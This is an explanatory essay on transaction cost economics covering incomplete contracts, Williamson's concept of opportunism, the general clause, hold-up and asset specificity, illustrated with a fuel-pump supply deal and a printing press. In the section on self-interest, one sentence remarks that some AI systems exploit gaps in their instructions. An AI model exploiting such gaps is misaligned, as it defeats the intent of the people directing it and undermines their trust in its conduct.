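# Opportunism and hold-up under incomplete contracts in transaction cost economics

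## Why are complex contracts always incomplete?

Transaction cost economics explains why people and firms make some exchanges on the open market, some through long contracts and some inside a single firm. It compares transaction costs, which are the costs of arranging, monitoring, adapting and enforcing an exchange, as distinct from the cost of producing the good. Oliver Williamson, the American economist who did most to develop the field, began in 1971 with a paper on why firms make some of their own inputs. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) starts from the premise that "all complex contracts are incomplete" because human rationality has limits.

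An invented deal illustrates why complex contracts are incomplete. A parts maker agrees to supply a car maker with fuel pumps for ten years. The contract sets a price per pump, a monthly quantity, the dimensions, a test for every pump and a penalty for late delivery. In year two the price of copper triples. In year three the car maker redesigns its engine and wants a smaller pump. The parts maker then finds a process that cuts its costs by a fifth, and in year six the government announces an end to the sale of petrol cars. Some pumps pass the test but whine loudly enough for drivers to complain. These events raise the questions of who pays for the copper, whether the parts maker must retool and at whose expense, and who keeps the saving from the new process. Good lawyers would have foreseen some of this and drafted a clause on copper, but they would not have foreseen all of it. The copper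 clause would also raise its own questions, such as which copper price to use and over how many months to average it.

### Coase's question

The car maker could avoid the contract by making the pumps itself. Ronald Coase, a British economist, began to ask why firms do such things as a student in London, where his teachers described an economy coordinated by prices, with nobody in charge. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase observed that this description fails inside a factory, where a workman moves from one department to another "because he is ordered to do so", not because relative prices have changed. If the market can direct production, why does anyone set up a firm and pay managers to direct it? The politics of the time made the question sharper because, as Coase recalled in *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Lenin had said that Russia's economy would run as one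 big factory, and many Western economists called that impossible even though the West had some extremely large factories of its own.

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. He first ruled out three other explanations. Some people might accept lower pay to work under somebody, but most seem to prefer being their own master. Others might pay to give orders, but bosses are usually paid for directing. Buyers might prefer goods made by firms, but firms exist even in trades where this preference could not matter. Coase later listed the costs of using a market, which include discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting goods and arranging to settle disputes. A firm saves part of these costs by replacing many contracts with one, in which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits in return for pay. It survives only if it coordinates the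 work more cheaply than the market or another firm would.

Coase wrote of "marketing costs" in 1937. The term "transaction costs" came later (Essential Scholars, 2023), and some economists now use it more broadly, for the cost of establishing and maintaining property rights. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1991) gave Coase the Nobel Memorial Prize, it remarked that economists had until recently taken institutions such as firms as given and had usually thought it unnecessary or futile to explain them.

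Once economists looked for transaction costs, they found them everywhere, and Williamson concedes that the concept earned a bad name because anyone could invoke one after the fact to explain anything. He therefore counts a transaction cost as relevant only if it differs between the arrangements being compared. For example, the pump maker's legal fees are irrelevant if the car maker would spend as much settling the same matter between two of its own departments.

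### Bounded rationality

Williamson's reason for expecting gaps in contracts comes from Herbert Simon, a leading figure at Carnegie when Williamson took his doctorate there. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5. Two city agencies ran the playgrounds together and agreed on the aims, but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to Simon's textbooks, the managers should have compared the return on the last dollar of each. They could not, because nobody had a measure of what a dollar of supervision produced. The two men also had different ideas of what a playground was. One pictured a green space in a grey city, and the other a place where children played with adult guidance.

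The classical model of choice, as Simon describes it, requires a person to know every alternative, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how he values those consequences now and in the future, and compare them all on one consistent scale. Real people search for alternatives, know the consequences poorly, and stop when they find something good enough, which Simon coined the word "satisficing" to describe. He called the general condition bounded rationality, which his dictionary entry *Rationality, bounded* (2008) defines as choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits in both knowledge and computational capacity. People with these limits still mean to act rationally and succeed up to a point, so the term doesn't imply stupidity or caprice.

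Simon's main conclusion was about how people choose, while Williamson (2002), in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure*, drew one about contracts. Parties who cannot list every alternative and compute every consequence cannot write terms for them all, so they will later have to adapt to disturbances that arise from "gaps, errors, and omissions" in the contract. Williamson deduced that complex contracts are always incomplete from this human limitation, rather than from a count of contracts. The claim does not extend to simple exchanges such as a cash purchase of milk, which is over before anything the buyer and shopkeeper failed to discuss can go wrong.

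### The benchmark

Economists define an incomplete contract by comparing it with a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what each party must do in every possible state of the world. A state is a full description of everything that affects the deal. In the pump case, it would include the copper price, the engine design, the law on petrol cars and the condition of the plant. An incomplete contract lacks an enforceable provision for some of these states, or for some of the actions the parties might take in them.

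Nobody expects a contract for a ten-year deal to be complete, because it would have to cover too many possibilities. Even if only ten things matter to the pump contract and each can take three values in a given year, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states that year. If the right terms in year two also depend on what happened in year one, the parties need to provide for about 3.5 billion two-year histories.

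A contract's length is a poor guide to its completeness. A short clause that fixes the price "whatever happens" may be a bad one, but it covers every state of the world and so leaves no gap on price. In *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the theory, Tirole (1999) calls a simple contract only "apparently incomplete" if it brings about the outcome the parties want, among those open to them. He adds that economists have no clear definition of incomplete contracting, although almost all of them agree that actual contracts look quite incomplete. In practice, theorists assume that certain kinds of contract are unavailable and study what the parties can do with the rest.

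### Where the gaps come from

Some events occur to nobody. Neither pump firm has a clause for a shortage of a microchip that neither knew its machines contained.

The inability to describe future events is the most familiar explanation of incompleteness and also the most disputed. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that parties who can attach probabilities to their future payoffs may lose nothing by being unable to describe the events behind them. Tirole illustrates this with a research unit that hopes to invent something for a customer, though neither can describe the invention in advance. They can still agree that the unit will describe a technique once it has one, and that the customer will then either accept it at a price set today or refuse it and pay nothing. The unit has no reason to offer a useless technique, because it would earn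 no money. The scheme is weaker if the two can renegotiate, because a customer facing a high price can refuse a good invention and then bargain for it again. In Tirole's model, where bargainers split the gain equally, she can always secure at least half its value. Fares (2005), in *Quels fondements à l'incomplétude des contrats?*, likewise concludes that the usual reasons for incompleteness, including indescribable events, are not necessarily relevant.

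The objection works well against theorists who assume that parties are rational enough to forecast every payoff but cannot name the events that produce them. It is weaker against Williamson, who starts from Simon's idea of bounded rationality. A pump maker who has never heard of the microchip has no obvious way to put a probability on the loss it will cause.

Other events are easy to foresee but not worth the trouble of thinking through and writing into the contract. Both firms know that a flood could close the road to the plant, but neither pays a lawyer to draft terms for the detour. Enforcing a clause that the parties have drafted also costs money. The contract forbids scratched housings, but a lawsuit over one pallet of scratched pumps would cost more than the pallet is worth.

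A court may also be unable to establish facts that both parties know. A fact is observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a judge or another enforcer. Engineers from both firms may agree that a pump whines, but a judge with two opposed expert reports can't tell whether it is louder than the contract's word "quiet" allowed. A court can't enforce a promise that depends on a fact the parties can observe but not verify. Williamson's example is a manager who promises to treat machinery with due care, since neglect comes to light only after a delay and is hard to prove. In a footnote, Williamson complains that economists widely assume it is enough for the two parties to share knowledge, when the arbiter has to share it too.

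Finally, people leave gaps on purpose. The car maker reserves the right to choose each season's packaging because it does not yet know what it will want, and the parts maker hardly minds. Coase wrote in 1937 that the longer a contract runs, "the less possible, and indeed, the less desirable" it is for the buyer to specify what the other side must do. Simon formalized the idea in 1951 and liked to explain it with the example of a secretary. Her employer does not know when he hires her which letters he will want typed, and she has no strong preference among them, so both benefit from letting him choose later. The arrangement works because she is nearly indifferent, unlike a parts maker that must retool for a smaller pump.

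### Before signing and after

Economists have responded to contractual incompleteness in two ways, which differ over whether the important work takes place before the parties sign and invest (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post).

Agency theory is the clearest example of ex ante work. A principal delegates a task to an agent, whose effort she cannot see. In the simplest version of Tirole's research example, the parties can describe the invention in advance and a court can verify it. The agent chooses an effort *e*, which is also the probability of success, and bears a private cost *g(e)*. Success is worth *V* to the principal. She cannot pay for effort, so she promises a reward *y* for success and nothing for failure. The agent has no money of its own to put at risk. It raises its effort until the marginal cost equals the reward, *g′(e) = y*. Knowing this, the principal picks *y* to maximise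 *e(V − y)*.

For illustration, let *V* be 100 and *g(e)* be 100*e*². The agent then chooses *e* = *y*/200, the principal does best with a reward of 50, and the project succeeds a quarter of the time. If the principal could see effort and pay for it, they would choose *e* = 0.5, and their joint expected gain would be 25 instead of 18.75. This loss occurs even though the contract has no gaps and leaves the parties nothing to settle after signing.

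Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended this kind of analysis in 1991 to agents with several tasks, only some of which produce results the principal can observe. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) illustrates their finding with a school. If the school ties a teacher's pay closely to test scores, the teacher may neglect creativity, which is hard to measure. The remedy is still a better pay formula chosen at the start, one that makes pay less sensitive to scores.

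Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize with Holmström, studied the limits of contracts. He recalls settling on the question of why one firm would ever buy another when it could sign a contract with it instead. Williamson nevertheless groups Hart's field, the formal theory of property rights, with agency theory as work on getting incentives right at the outset.

Williamson's own theory focuses on what happens after the contract is signed (ex post). He sees adaptation as the main purpose of economic organisation, so in the pump deal he would ask who decides about the smaller pump in year three, by what procedure, and how quickly. Economists in his tradition call the arrangement that settles such matters a governance structure.

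Yet it is not obvious why firms should find it hard to settle what a contract leaves out. When the price of copper triples, the two firms still gain from trading, and they could meet for an afternoon and divide the extra cost. Coase showed in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, parties would always reach an efficient arrangement, whatever rights they started with. Many real firms come close enough. Williamson thinks that most people do what they say most of the time, and he borrows from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn the view of a contract as a rough framework around which working relations vary, with the courts as a last resort. He calls incompleteness inconsequential where that framework is enough. Since one pair of firms can settle a missing clause in an afternoon while the same gap ends another pair's relationship, the damage must depend on how the parties behave once they find the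 gap and on what each would lose by walking away.

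## What is opportunism, and does the theory need it?

Suppose that in year three the car maker asks for its smaller pump, and the parts maker replies that retooling will cost $8 million, though its own engineers estimated $4 million. The contract has no clause on retooling, so the parts maker has broken none of its terms. Oliver Williamson calls this conduct opportunism, which he defined in his 1975 book *Markets and Hierarchies* as "self-interest seeking with guile". Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, quotes another line from that book, in which economic man is "a much more subtle and devious creature" than economists usually suppose.

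In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) went on to list what the phrase covers. Lying, stealing and cheating are the blatant forms. He thought subtler deceit was more common and described it as incomplete or distorted disclosure, especially "calculated efforts to mislead, distort, disguise, obfuscate, or otherwise confuse". The deceit can be active, like the false quotation for retooling, or passive, as when the parts maker keeps quiet about its new, cheaper process. It can happen before or after the parties sign.

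Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, also includes the agent who will "conform to the letter but violate the spirit of an agreement". The parts maker might notice that the test in the contract does not measure noise, and switch to a cheaper bearing that whines, knowing every pump will still pass. This case does not quite fit a definition built on guile, because the parts maker need not hide anything. The same list includes deliberately provoking a breach. A car maker that wanted to leave the deal could keep changing its delivery slots until a lorry arrived late, and then claim the penalty. *Oliver Williamson's Opportunism*, a review of the concept, treats the word as a synonym for fraud. That is too narrow, since a court would be unlikely to find fraud in the whining pump.

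### Self-interest and moral hazard

Williamson distinguishes three degrees of self-interest, from obedience, the weakest, to opportunism, the strongest. An obedient official in a planned economy adopts the plan's goals as his own and has no others. Williamson remarked that robots meet this standard without social conditioning, though within a limited range. That example looks less convincing now that some AI systems exploit gaps in their instructions.

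Simple self-interest, the usual assumption in economics, lies between the two. A parts maker acting from simple self-interest charges whatever its patents and know-how allow, but it tells the truth about its costs when asked, reports events accurately and keeps its promises. Williamson quotes Peter Diamond's 1971 description of the people in standard economic models, who obey the rules of the game: "they do not embezzle funds, they do not rob banks". An opportunist obeys the rules only when that is more profitable than breaking them.

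The term "opportunism" is probably unnecessary. Klein (2006), in *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?*, points out that several leading theories of the firm do not rely on it. He argues that opportunism is ordinary self-interest applied to a wider set of choices, including whether to obey the rules. The distinction was useful in the early 1970s, when mainstream economists seldom analysed lying or reneging. Now that they do so routinely, Klein thinks it "probably confuses more than it clarifies". Joe Mahoney replied that people who break the rules require many more safeguards than people who follow them. Klein answered that he and Mahoney agreed, and in substance they did, since both expect some people to break promises when doing so benefits them.

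Insurers have older names for two kinds of opportunism. Adverse selection occurs when people who know they are bad risks buy cover without saying so, and moral hazard occurs when people who have cover take less care. A parts maker that hides the poor state of its plant to win a contract is an example of the first, and one that skimps on maintenance after winning is an example of the second. Williamson preferred the broader word "opportunism" partly because he thought the technical terms discouraged further inquiry. Economists who wrote about moral hazard tended to study how hard an agent works, because effort is easy to model. Williamson complained that they neglected managers who pursue power, status or job security. A bonus for results does little to prevent this, since it may take a very large payment to persuade a manager to give up power and status.

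### The general clause

Williamson bases his case for the concept on a thought experiment. Suppose that the two pump firms, knowing that their contract has gaps, add what Williamson calls a general clause. Each firm promises to disclose all relevant information candidly, to propose and cooperate in whatever course gives the largest joint profit, and to divide the gain without dispute in a ratio that the contract sets. The firms could write this clause in an afternoon, and it would apply to every event, including the microchip shortage, because it doesn't name particular events.

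For example, if the smaller pump is worth $10 million to the car maker and retooling costs the parts maker $4 million, the joint gain is $6 million. To split this equally under the clause, the car maker pays the parts maker $7 million, which leaves each firm $3 million better off without either having had to foresee the redesign.

The result depends on both firms keeping the promise. If the parts maker claims a cost of $8 million and the car maker believes it, the gain appears to be only $2 million, the payment rises to $9 million, and the parts maker gets $5 million of the true gain. The car maker may expect this and claim that the new pump is worth only $6 million. Retooling would then appear to lose $2 million, so the firms drop a change that would have earned them $6 million. Williamson expects firms to haggle at great cost over who gets the gain from a change, or never to mention the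 change because they expect the haggling to use up the gain.

A court can't rescue the clause, because a firm's candour is not verifiable. Williamson borrows from Thomas Hobbes the observation that words are "too weak to hold men to the performance of their covenants". He concludes that gaps in a contract do harm only where there is opportunism to exploit them. The dependence also runs the other way, since people with unlimited foresight could write a complete contract that left an opportunist nothing to exploit. Williamson set out the four combinations in 1985:

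| | Nobody is opportunistic | Some people are opportunistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlimited rationality** | No contracting problem at all | A complete contract deals with everything |
| **Bounded rationality** | The general clause deals with every gap | Serious contractual difficulties |

From the bottom row Williamson drew a large conclusion: "But for opportunism, most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish."

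Part of this argument is true by definition, because Williamson defines simple self-interest to include keeping promises, and a self-enforcing promise needs no enforcement. The substantive claim is that one short promise would be enough. For that to be true, the firms must not only be honest but also be able to tell which course brings the largest joint profit and to measure the gain they are dividing.

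Bounded rationality makes both doubtful. Honest engineers at the two firms might estimate the cost of retooling at $4 million and $6 million. The firms would still retool, since both figures are below $10 million, and would disagree only over whether the car maker owes $7 million or $8 million. But if the estimates were $8 million and $12 million, the firms would disagree over whether the clause required or forbade retooling.

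In a note to his four cases, Williamson granted that honest people of limited rationality would miss some opportunities and recognise some mistakes only after the fact, so their economy would do worse than one whose members had unlimited rationality. But the critical point, he insisted, was that merging the two firms would not cure these shortfalls. He therefore claimed only that, without opportunism, a single firm would do no better than two firms with a contract, though things might still go badly.

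### An unidentified minority

The argument does not require most people to be opportunists, and Williamson thought that most people give opportunism little or no thought most of the time. In his 1985 book, he assumes only that some individuals are opportunistic some of the time and that others can rarely tell in advance how trustworthy a person is. He took a harsher view in a 1979 footnote, quoted by Hodgson, where he wrote that even among the less opportunistic, "most have their price".

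A small minority of opportunists is enough to justify safeguards if nobody can identify them in advance. Suppose a car maker has twenty suppliers, and one of them will exploit a gap in its contract to extract $10 million. A right to audit the supplier's books would prevent this and costs $200,000 per contract. If the car maker knew which supplier to watch, it would spend $200,000 or buy elsewhere. Since it doesn't know, it does better to spend $4 million on auditing all twenty, even though nineteen of them would not have exploited the gap. Williamson makes the same point by citing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that society needs sanctions so that people who would obey voluntarily are not sacrificed to those who would not.

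The same reasoning explains why Williamson expected cooperatives that take their members' good intentions for granted to be fragile. An opportunist can join as easily as anyone else, so cooperatives must screen applicants and penalise abuse to last. He thought economists had misjudged whole economic systems by ignoring opportunism. In the 1930s debate over whether socialism could work, Oskar Lange argued that planners could allocate resources efficiently. Lange conceded that the real danger was bureaucracy but left that subject to sociologists, and Williamson complained that Lange and others then ignored the means of controlling managers.

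Safeguards also make the assumption hard to test. Williamson gives two reasons why people don't always act opportunistically: many are well socialised, and firms have already arranged their dealings to discourage it. A researcher who finds little cheating between firms can't tell from that alone whether the safeguards worked or were unnecessary.

### Social ties and calculated trust

Sociologists doubted that contracts and hierarchies explain why people deal honestly. Granovetter (1985) argued in *Economic Action and Social Structure* that social relations, more than institutional arrangements or general morality, are "mainly responsible for the production of trust in economic life". He argued that the usual economic accounts treat people as isolated atoms, while reformers who try to bring society back in "oversocialize" them, roughly by treating them as products of their upbringing. In his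 view, both neglect people's ongoing relationships. The parts maker's sales director may never try the $8 million trick because she has dealt with the same buyer for fifteen years and they know each other's colleagues.

Williamson replied that his theory has room for this. He distinguishes the institutional environment, which includes law, norms and customs, from the arrangements that particular firms make within it. A change in the environment alters the costs of those arrangements, so firms in a society with strong norms against cheating can use arrangements with fewer safeguards. This answers only part of Granovetter's objection, because he was writing about ties between particular people, not the norms of a whole society, and had already set general morality aside as an explanation.

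Williamson comes closer to agreeing with him in the 1985 book. He allows that the people who handle a contract may refuse to go along when their employers follow its letter but violate its spirit. He adds that relationships with personal trust survive greater stress and adapt more easily. In support, he cites Thomas Palay's studies of transport contracts, which suggest that the honour of the people who negotiate a deal is an added safeguard. The remaining dispute is over how often personal ties are strong enough to replace formal protection, and settling that requires evidence as well as argument.

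By 1993, Williamson wanted to keep the word "trust" out of the study of business. Several sociologists had begun to define trust as a calculation. In one version, a buyer trusts a supplier if it thinks the supplier is likely enough to behave well to be worth dealing with. Williamson answered that "calculated trust is a contradiction in terms". A buyer who weighs the odds is taking a risk, and economists already have terms for risk. If the buyer offers the supplier some protection in return for a lower price, Williamson would call this a credible commitment.

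He supports this with the case of efficient breach. Sometimes supplying the goods costs more than they are worth to the buyer, and the parties to a well-designed contract expect the supplier to default. People readily speak of breaking a commercial contract efficiently, but it sounds odd to speak of betraying someone's trust efficiently. He is right that the word "trust" adds nothing if it means no more than a favourable estimate of probability. But some business partners may rely on each other without estimating anything, as his own earlier remarks about personal honour suggest, and a better definition of trust does not change how they behave.

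### Does the assumption produce what it predicts?

Management scholars raised a more practical worry, that the theory's assumption of opportunism can bring about the behaviour it describes. Ghoshal and Moran (1996) argued this in *Bad for practice*, where they observed that the theory's proponents want to influence managers as well as explain firms. Sanford Jacoby had described a similar mechanism in 1990, in a passage that Hodgson quotes. Managers who presume that workers are opportunistic impose supervision, rules and deferred rewards, and the workers correctly read these controls as signs of distrust and resent them.

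This objection concerns what happens when people act on the theory. It does not affect the reasoning about the general clause, but it does change the estimated cost of safeguards. The audit right in the example above costs $200,000 per contract only if it does not change how the nineteen honest suppliers feel about the car maker. If they start to withhold small favours that an audit cannot check, such as an early warning about a delay, the total cost is higher.

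Williamson answered in the same year. In a passage that Klein quotes from his 1996 book *The Mechanisms of Governance*, Williamson says the purpose of assuming opportunism is to avoid the "contractual naivete" of relying on bare promises, and to prompt people to identify and reduce hazards. Klein adds that critics such as Ghoshal and Moran misread the assumption as a statement about human nature, when it is a device for explaining contracts. The assumption also does not recommend suspicion for its own sake. Machiavelli advised princes to break faith when it suited them because other people would do the same. Williamson calls such pre-emptive opportunism a very primitive response, and says a wise prince gives and receives credible commitments.

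The answer refutes the charge that Williamson thinks badly of everyone, but it does not show that safeguards leave people's attitudes unchanged. Williamson himself had called it "a constant concern" that firms might push calculation to dysfunctional extremes. The theory has no reason to exclude the harm done by signalling distrust, which is another transaction cost.

### Mistakes and honest conflict

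Hodgson attacks the logic of the argument and leaves aside how common opportunism is. He traces an instruction from a manager's intention to an employee's action. The manager puts only part of the intention into words, and the employee interprets those words through her own experience. She may then deliberately depart from the instruction. Finally she acts, and the result may differ from what she meant to do. Opportunism can enter only when she deliberately departs from the instruction, and even then she may have another motive, such as a moral objection or a belief that the instruction would harm the company.

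His example is about a British relative who worked as a personal assistant in the United States. She showed her boss a one-page document, and he told her to "post it". In British usage "post" means "mail", so she thought he wanted it sent to the person named on it, but he wanted it put on the company notice board.

Hodgson infers that firms would still need governance in a world without opportunists, because governance limits misunderstanding as well as cheating. He adds that a contract with a provision for every event would not help, because people can read the same provision in different ways. This is an objection to the top row of Williamson's table as well as the bottom, unless unlimited foresight also brings perfectly clear language. He also cites Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward, who wrote in 1988 that "different but honest perceptions can lead to disputes that are costly to resolve".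 Hodgson doesn't try to show how often misinterpretation happens, and says that his argument requires only a significant potential for it.

Williamson admitted that people make mistakes and denied only that a change of organisation would cure them, so the possibility of mistakes does not by itself refute him. Foss and Weber (2016), in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, challenge that denial by arguing that some ways of organising a firm cause more honest conflict than others. They start from research on mental shortcuts. People who work in the same department come to share a view of a project, and often a private vocabulary. In one biopharmaceutical company, "PC" could mean "placebo control", "preclinical", "personal computer" or "politically correct", depending on the division.

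Foss and Weber describe several kinds of conflict that can arise without guile. People may interpret the same task differently, as when Sony asked its music, video and game divisions to create an online delivery system and got three incompatible ones. Two groups may both believe a job is theirs. At the *New York Times*, the print circulation and digital units each thought they controlled the pricing of the paper's iPad edition. People also tend to judge themselves or their own group too kindly compared with others. That bias matters for the general clause, because two firms that each honestly overrate their own contribution will disagree about how to divide the gain.

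The remedy for one kind of conflict can make another worse. Foss and Weber expect a firm organised by function, with separate departments for engineering and marketing, to suffer most from clashing interpretations but least from disputes over who does what, because the departments are so different that people stop to ask. They expect the reverse in a firm that forms and dissolves teams for each project. They derive these predictions from psychology. The predictions are about different ways of running one firm, whereas Williamson's denial was about how one firm compares with two firms linked by a contract.

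Even critics such as Foss and Weber do not propose removing opportunism from the theory. Lumineau and Verbeke (2016), in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, welcomed their article partly because decades of credible criticism had done little to provide an alternative. Weber, Foss and Lindenberg (2023) later argued, in *The Role of Cognition and Motivation in Understanding Internal Governance*, that the theory explains little about why hierarchies fail because it leaves out how different hierarchies affect their members' motives.

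### Would honest disagreement break the general clause?

Honest disagreement would break the clause as Williamson wrote it, because he has the parties divide their gains "without dispute", but the clause is easy to repair. The two firms whose engineers honestly put the cost of retooling at $8 million and $12 million both want what is best for the pair, know that they may be wrong, and lose if the argument drags on. They therefore have every reason to choose an engineer they both respect, tell her everything they know and do what she decides. She will sometimes decide wrongly, but her decision will end the dispute. Hodgson says in a footnote that parties who fully shared their aims might similarly need only to consult each other or let one of them decide.

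An engineer with the power to decide is still a governance structure, though a slight one. Hodgson is therefore right that governance would exist even without opportunism, and a claim he quotes from Williamson (1999), that "conflict and haggling" never appear in groups without opportunism, goes too far. Honest disagreement might give the single firm some advantage. If the two sides disagree every week, a manager who is already in charge may settle matters more cheaply than an outsider they must brief each time. Hodgson cites evidence from Wernerfelt (1997) that cheaper adjustment within employment is an important reason the modern firm exists.

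Opportunism explains the expensive part of governance, which honest disagreement does not. If the parts maker may lie, the engineer cannot rely on its figures and needs a right to inspect its books. The loser may follow her ruling to the letter but defeat its purpose, so the winner will also want a bond or a penalty. Opportunism also makes honest disputes harder to settle. Foss and Weber note that people in a conflict over roles may accuse each other of opportunism when neither intended any. In Williamson's thought experiment, nobody would make that accusation because everyone would know there were no opportunists. The two pump firms do not know that, so an honest estimate of $12 million can look exactly like a dishonest one.

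How much an opportunist can take depends on the other side's alternatives. If the car maker could buy the smaller pump next week from any of ten other suppliers, a false quotation of $8 million would merely lose the parts maker the order.

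## How does hold-up work?

Ten suppliers may well have competed for the pump contract before the car maker signed it. By year three, the car maker depends on the parts maker it chose, because only that firm has spent two years building machines, training staff and learning how the engine behaves. The parts maker also depends on the car maker, because its machines make a pump that fits only the car maker's engine. Economists call it hold-up when either firm uses the other's sunk investment to force better terms.

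Brooks writes in *The holdup game* that by the early twentieth century Americans had extended the word "hold-up" from armed robbery of travellers to a lawful kind of extortion. The economist John Commons used it in 1924 for bargaining that came close to immorality without breaking the law. Brooks credits Victor Goldberg with reviving the word in 1976. Goldberg described a firm that can choose among several suppliers until it decides where to build its plant. After that decision, competition protects the firm less, and its supplier is "in a position to 'hold up' the customer".

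### Investments that suit one partner

A relationship-specific investment is spending that is worth much more with one trading partner than with any other. Williamson calls this property asset specificity, and in his 1985 book he described it as "the big locomotive" behind much of what his theory predicts.

Whether an asset is specific does not depend on whether accountants class its cost as fixed or variable. A fleet of lorries is a fixed cost, but its owner can sell it or hire it out to almost anyone. Teaching a new employee one firm's procedures may count as a variable cost, yet the firm loses the money if the employee leaves. The firms usually have some choice about how specific their assets are. Special-purpose machines make a pump more cheaply if the contract runs to its end, while general-purpose machines cost more to run but let either firm leave early. In 1985, Williamson distinguished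 four kinds of specific asset and expected firms to handle each differently.

| Kind of specificity | Example from the pump deal | Arrangement Williamson expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Site** | A pump plant next door to the engine plant, which saves transport and stock but would cost too much to move | One owner for both plants |
| **Physical** | Dies that shape only this pump's housing | The buyer owns the dies and invites suppliers to bid for the work |
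| **Human** | Engineers who have learned this engine's quirks on the job | Employment, in place of a contract between firms |
| **Dedicated** | An ordinary assembly line that the parts maker added only to fill the car maker's orders | Separate firms, with a contract that exposes both sides to loss |

Dies are highly specific but easy to move, so a buyer that owns them can take them back after a quarrel and reopen the bidding. With dedicated assets, the machines are ordinary, but no other customer would buy so many pumps at once. Williamson thought firms in this position would seldom merge and would instead expand the deal so that the buyer also had something at risk. He noted the paradox that both might prefer a larger total risk if they shared it more evenly.

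Benjamin Klein, in *Asset specificity and holdups*, notes that Williamson had added two more kinds by 1991: brand-name capital and temporal specificity, which arises when a product loses its value if it comes late. (This is not the Peter Klein who doubted that the theory needed the word "opportunism".)

Both sides can be exposed to hold-up, most clearly in cases of human specificity. Williamson quotes the economist Alfred Marshall on a head clerk who knows his firm's people and affairs so well that his departure might cost it several times his salary, though he probably could not earn half that salary elsewhere. The firm could therefore cut his pay substantially before he would leave, and he could demand a large rise before the firm would let him go.

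Hold-up requires both specific assets and a change in conditions. If conditions never changed, either firm could insist on the original terms and a court could enforce them. A change, such as a redesigned engine or a jump in the price of copper, gives one side a reason, or a pretext, to reopen the deal. If no assets are specific, this does no harm because either firm can find another trading partner.

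### From many bidders to one partner

Williamson calls the move from many bidders before signing to one partner afterwards the "fundamental transformation". Suppose competition sets the price of a pump at $50. Two years later, a rival would have to build its own machines and learn the engine, so it would charge $60. If the parts maker lost the car maker's business, it could convert its machines and earn the equivalent of $42 a pump from someone else. At any price between $42 and $60, both firms are now better off trading with each other than separating. If they renegotiate, competition will no longer hold the price at $50.

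Two firms can trade for years without this transformation taking place. A bolt supplier, for example, may keep the same customer for twenty years just by matching its rivals' prices every time. The transformation can also happen without special machinery at the outset, because staff at the two firms learn each other's methods and develop a shared shorthand that a new supplier would need time to learn.

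Economists had long accepted that contract terms are competitive when there are many bidders and monopolistic when there is only one, but they had paid little attention to what happens after the winner starts work. Williamson gives three reasons: economists found it convenient to imagine a single comprehensive contract that settled everything at the start, they were reluctant to assume opportunism, and they had only recently worked out what makes an asset specific.

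### The printing press

How much one partner can take from another depends on what each could do without the other. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day for printing. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day over its life, so the owner breaks even. If he moved the press elsewhere, it would bring him the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

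Once the press is in place, its purchase price no longer affects whether the owner should keep it there. He needs only enough revenue to cover the running costs and match what the press would bring elsewhere. Whatever he earns beyond that is the quasi-rent:

$5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day.

This money is called a quasi-rent rather than profit because the owner needs all of it to recover what he paid for the press. It looks like a surplus only because he has already paid.

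A second publisher at the same site would give up to $3,500 a day for the press. If the first publisher offered less than that, the owner would switch. The most that the first publisher can take is therefore the appropriable part of the quasi-rent:

$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day.

At a price just above $3,500, the owner has about $2,000 left after running costs to put toward the $4,000 a day that the press costs him. He loses nearly $2,000 a day but would lose more by leaving. Without the second publisher, he would stay for any price above $2,500, and the whole $3,000 would be at risk.

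The publisher needs only an excuse to demand a lower rent. In the example, he might claim that his newspaper is doing badly and that he cannot go on unless the owner accepts, say, $4,000. The owner cannot easily check this, and $4,000 is still more than the second publisher would pay.

The owner can also hold up the publisher, and Klein and colleagues suggest that this may be the more realistic danger. A newspaper cannot sell a missed edition the next day. If the publisher cannot quickly find another press, the owner can ask for more than $5,500 and blame breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court. If emergency printing elsewhere would cost the publisher $7,500 a day, the owner could push the price up to almost that much, just as the publisher could push it down to almost $3,500.

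Even a contract that a court would enforce gives limited protection. The owner could threaten to remove the press. Removing it would be illegal, and a judge might forbid it, but the newspaper would suffer heavy losses if it missed even a few editions before the judge acted. Klein and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Book printing can be delayed and can be done anywhere in the United States. Magazines fall between the two, and their publishers tend to hire presses under long-term contracts.

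Hold-up doesn't require a monopoly in the usual sense. Even if hundreds of firms could buy presses and offer them to the publisher, he could still take the quasi-rent earned by the press already installed. Conversely, a licensed taxi driver in a city that limits the number of taxis earns a monopoly rent, but no single passenger can hold him up because he can carry anyone.

Hold-up does not require a lie either. A publisher who announces that he will pay $3,600 from Monday because the owner has nowhere better to go deceives nobody. Benjamin Klein therefore objects to Williamson's definition of opportunism as self-interest with guile. He argues that hold-up needs only a change in conditions that the contract does not cover, and a gain large enough to outweigh the damage to the offender's reputation. He is right about the mechanism, since the owner can lose the $2,000 to an honest threat as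 easily as to a dishonest one. Deceit matters more for how long the two sides argue and whether they reach agreement.

Klein also changed his account of whether the victim expects a hold-up. The 1978 article defined opportunistic behaviour as an unanticipated failure to honour the contract. Klein later wrote that firms know when they sign that a hold-up may occur. The risk of a hold-up can deter a press owner from buying the press only if the owner foresees it.

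### Why the threat reduces investment

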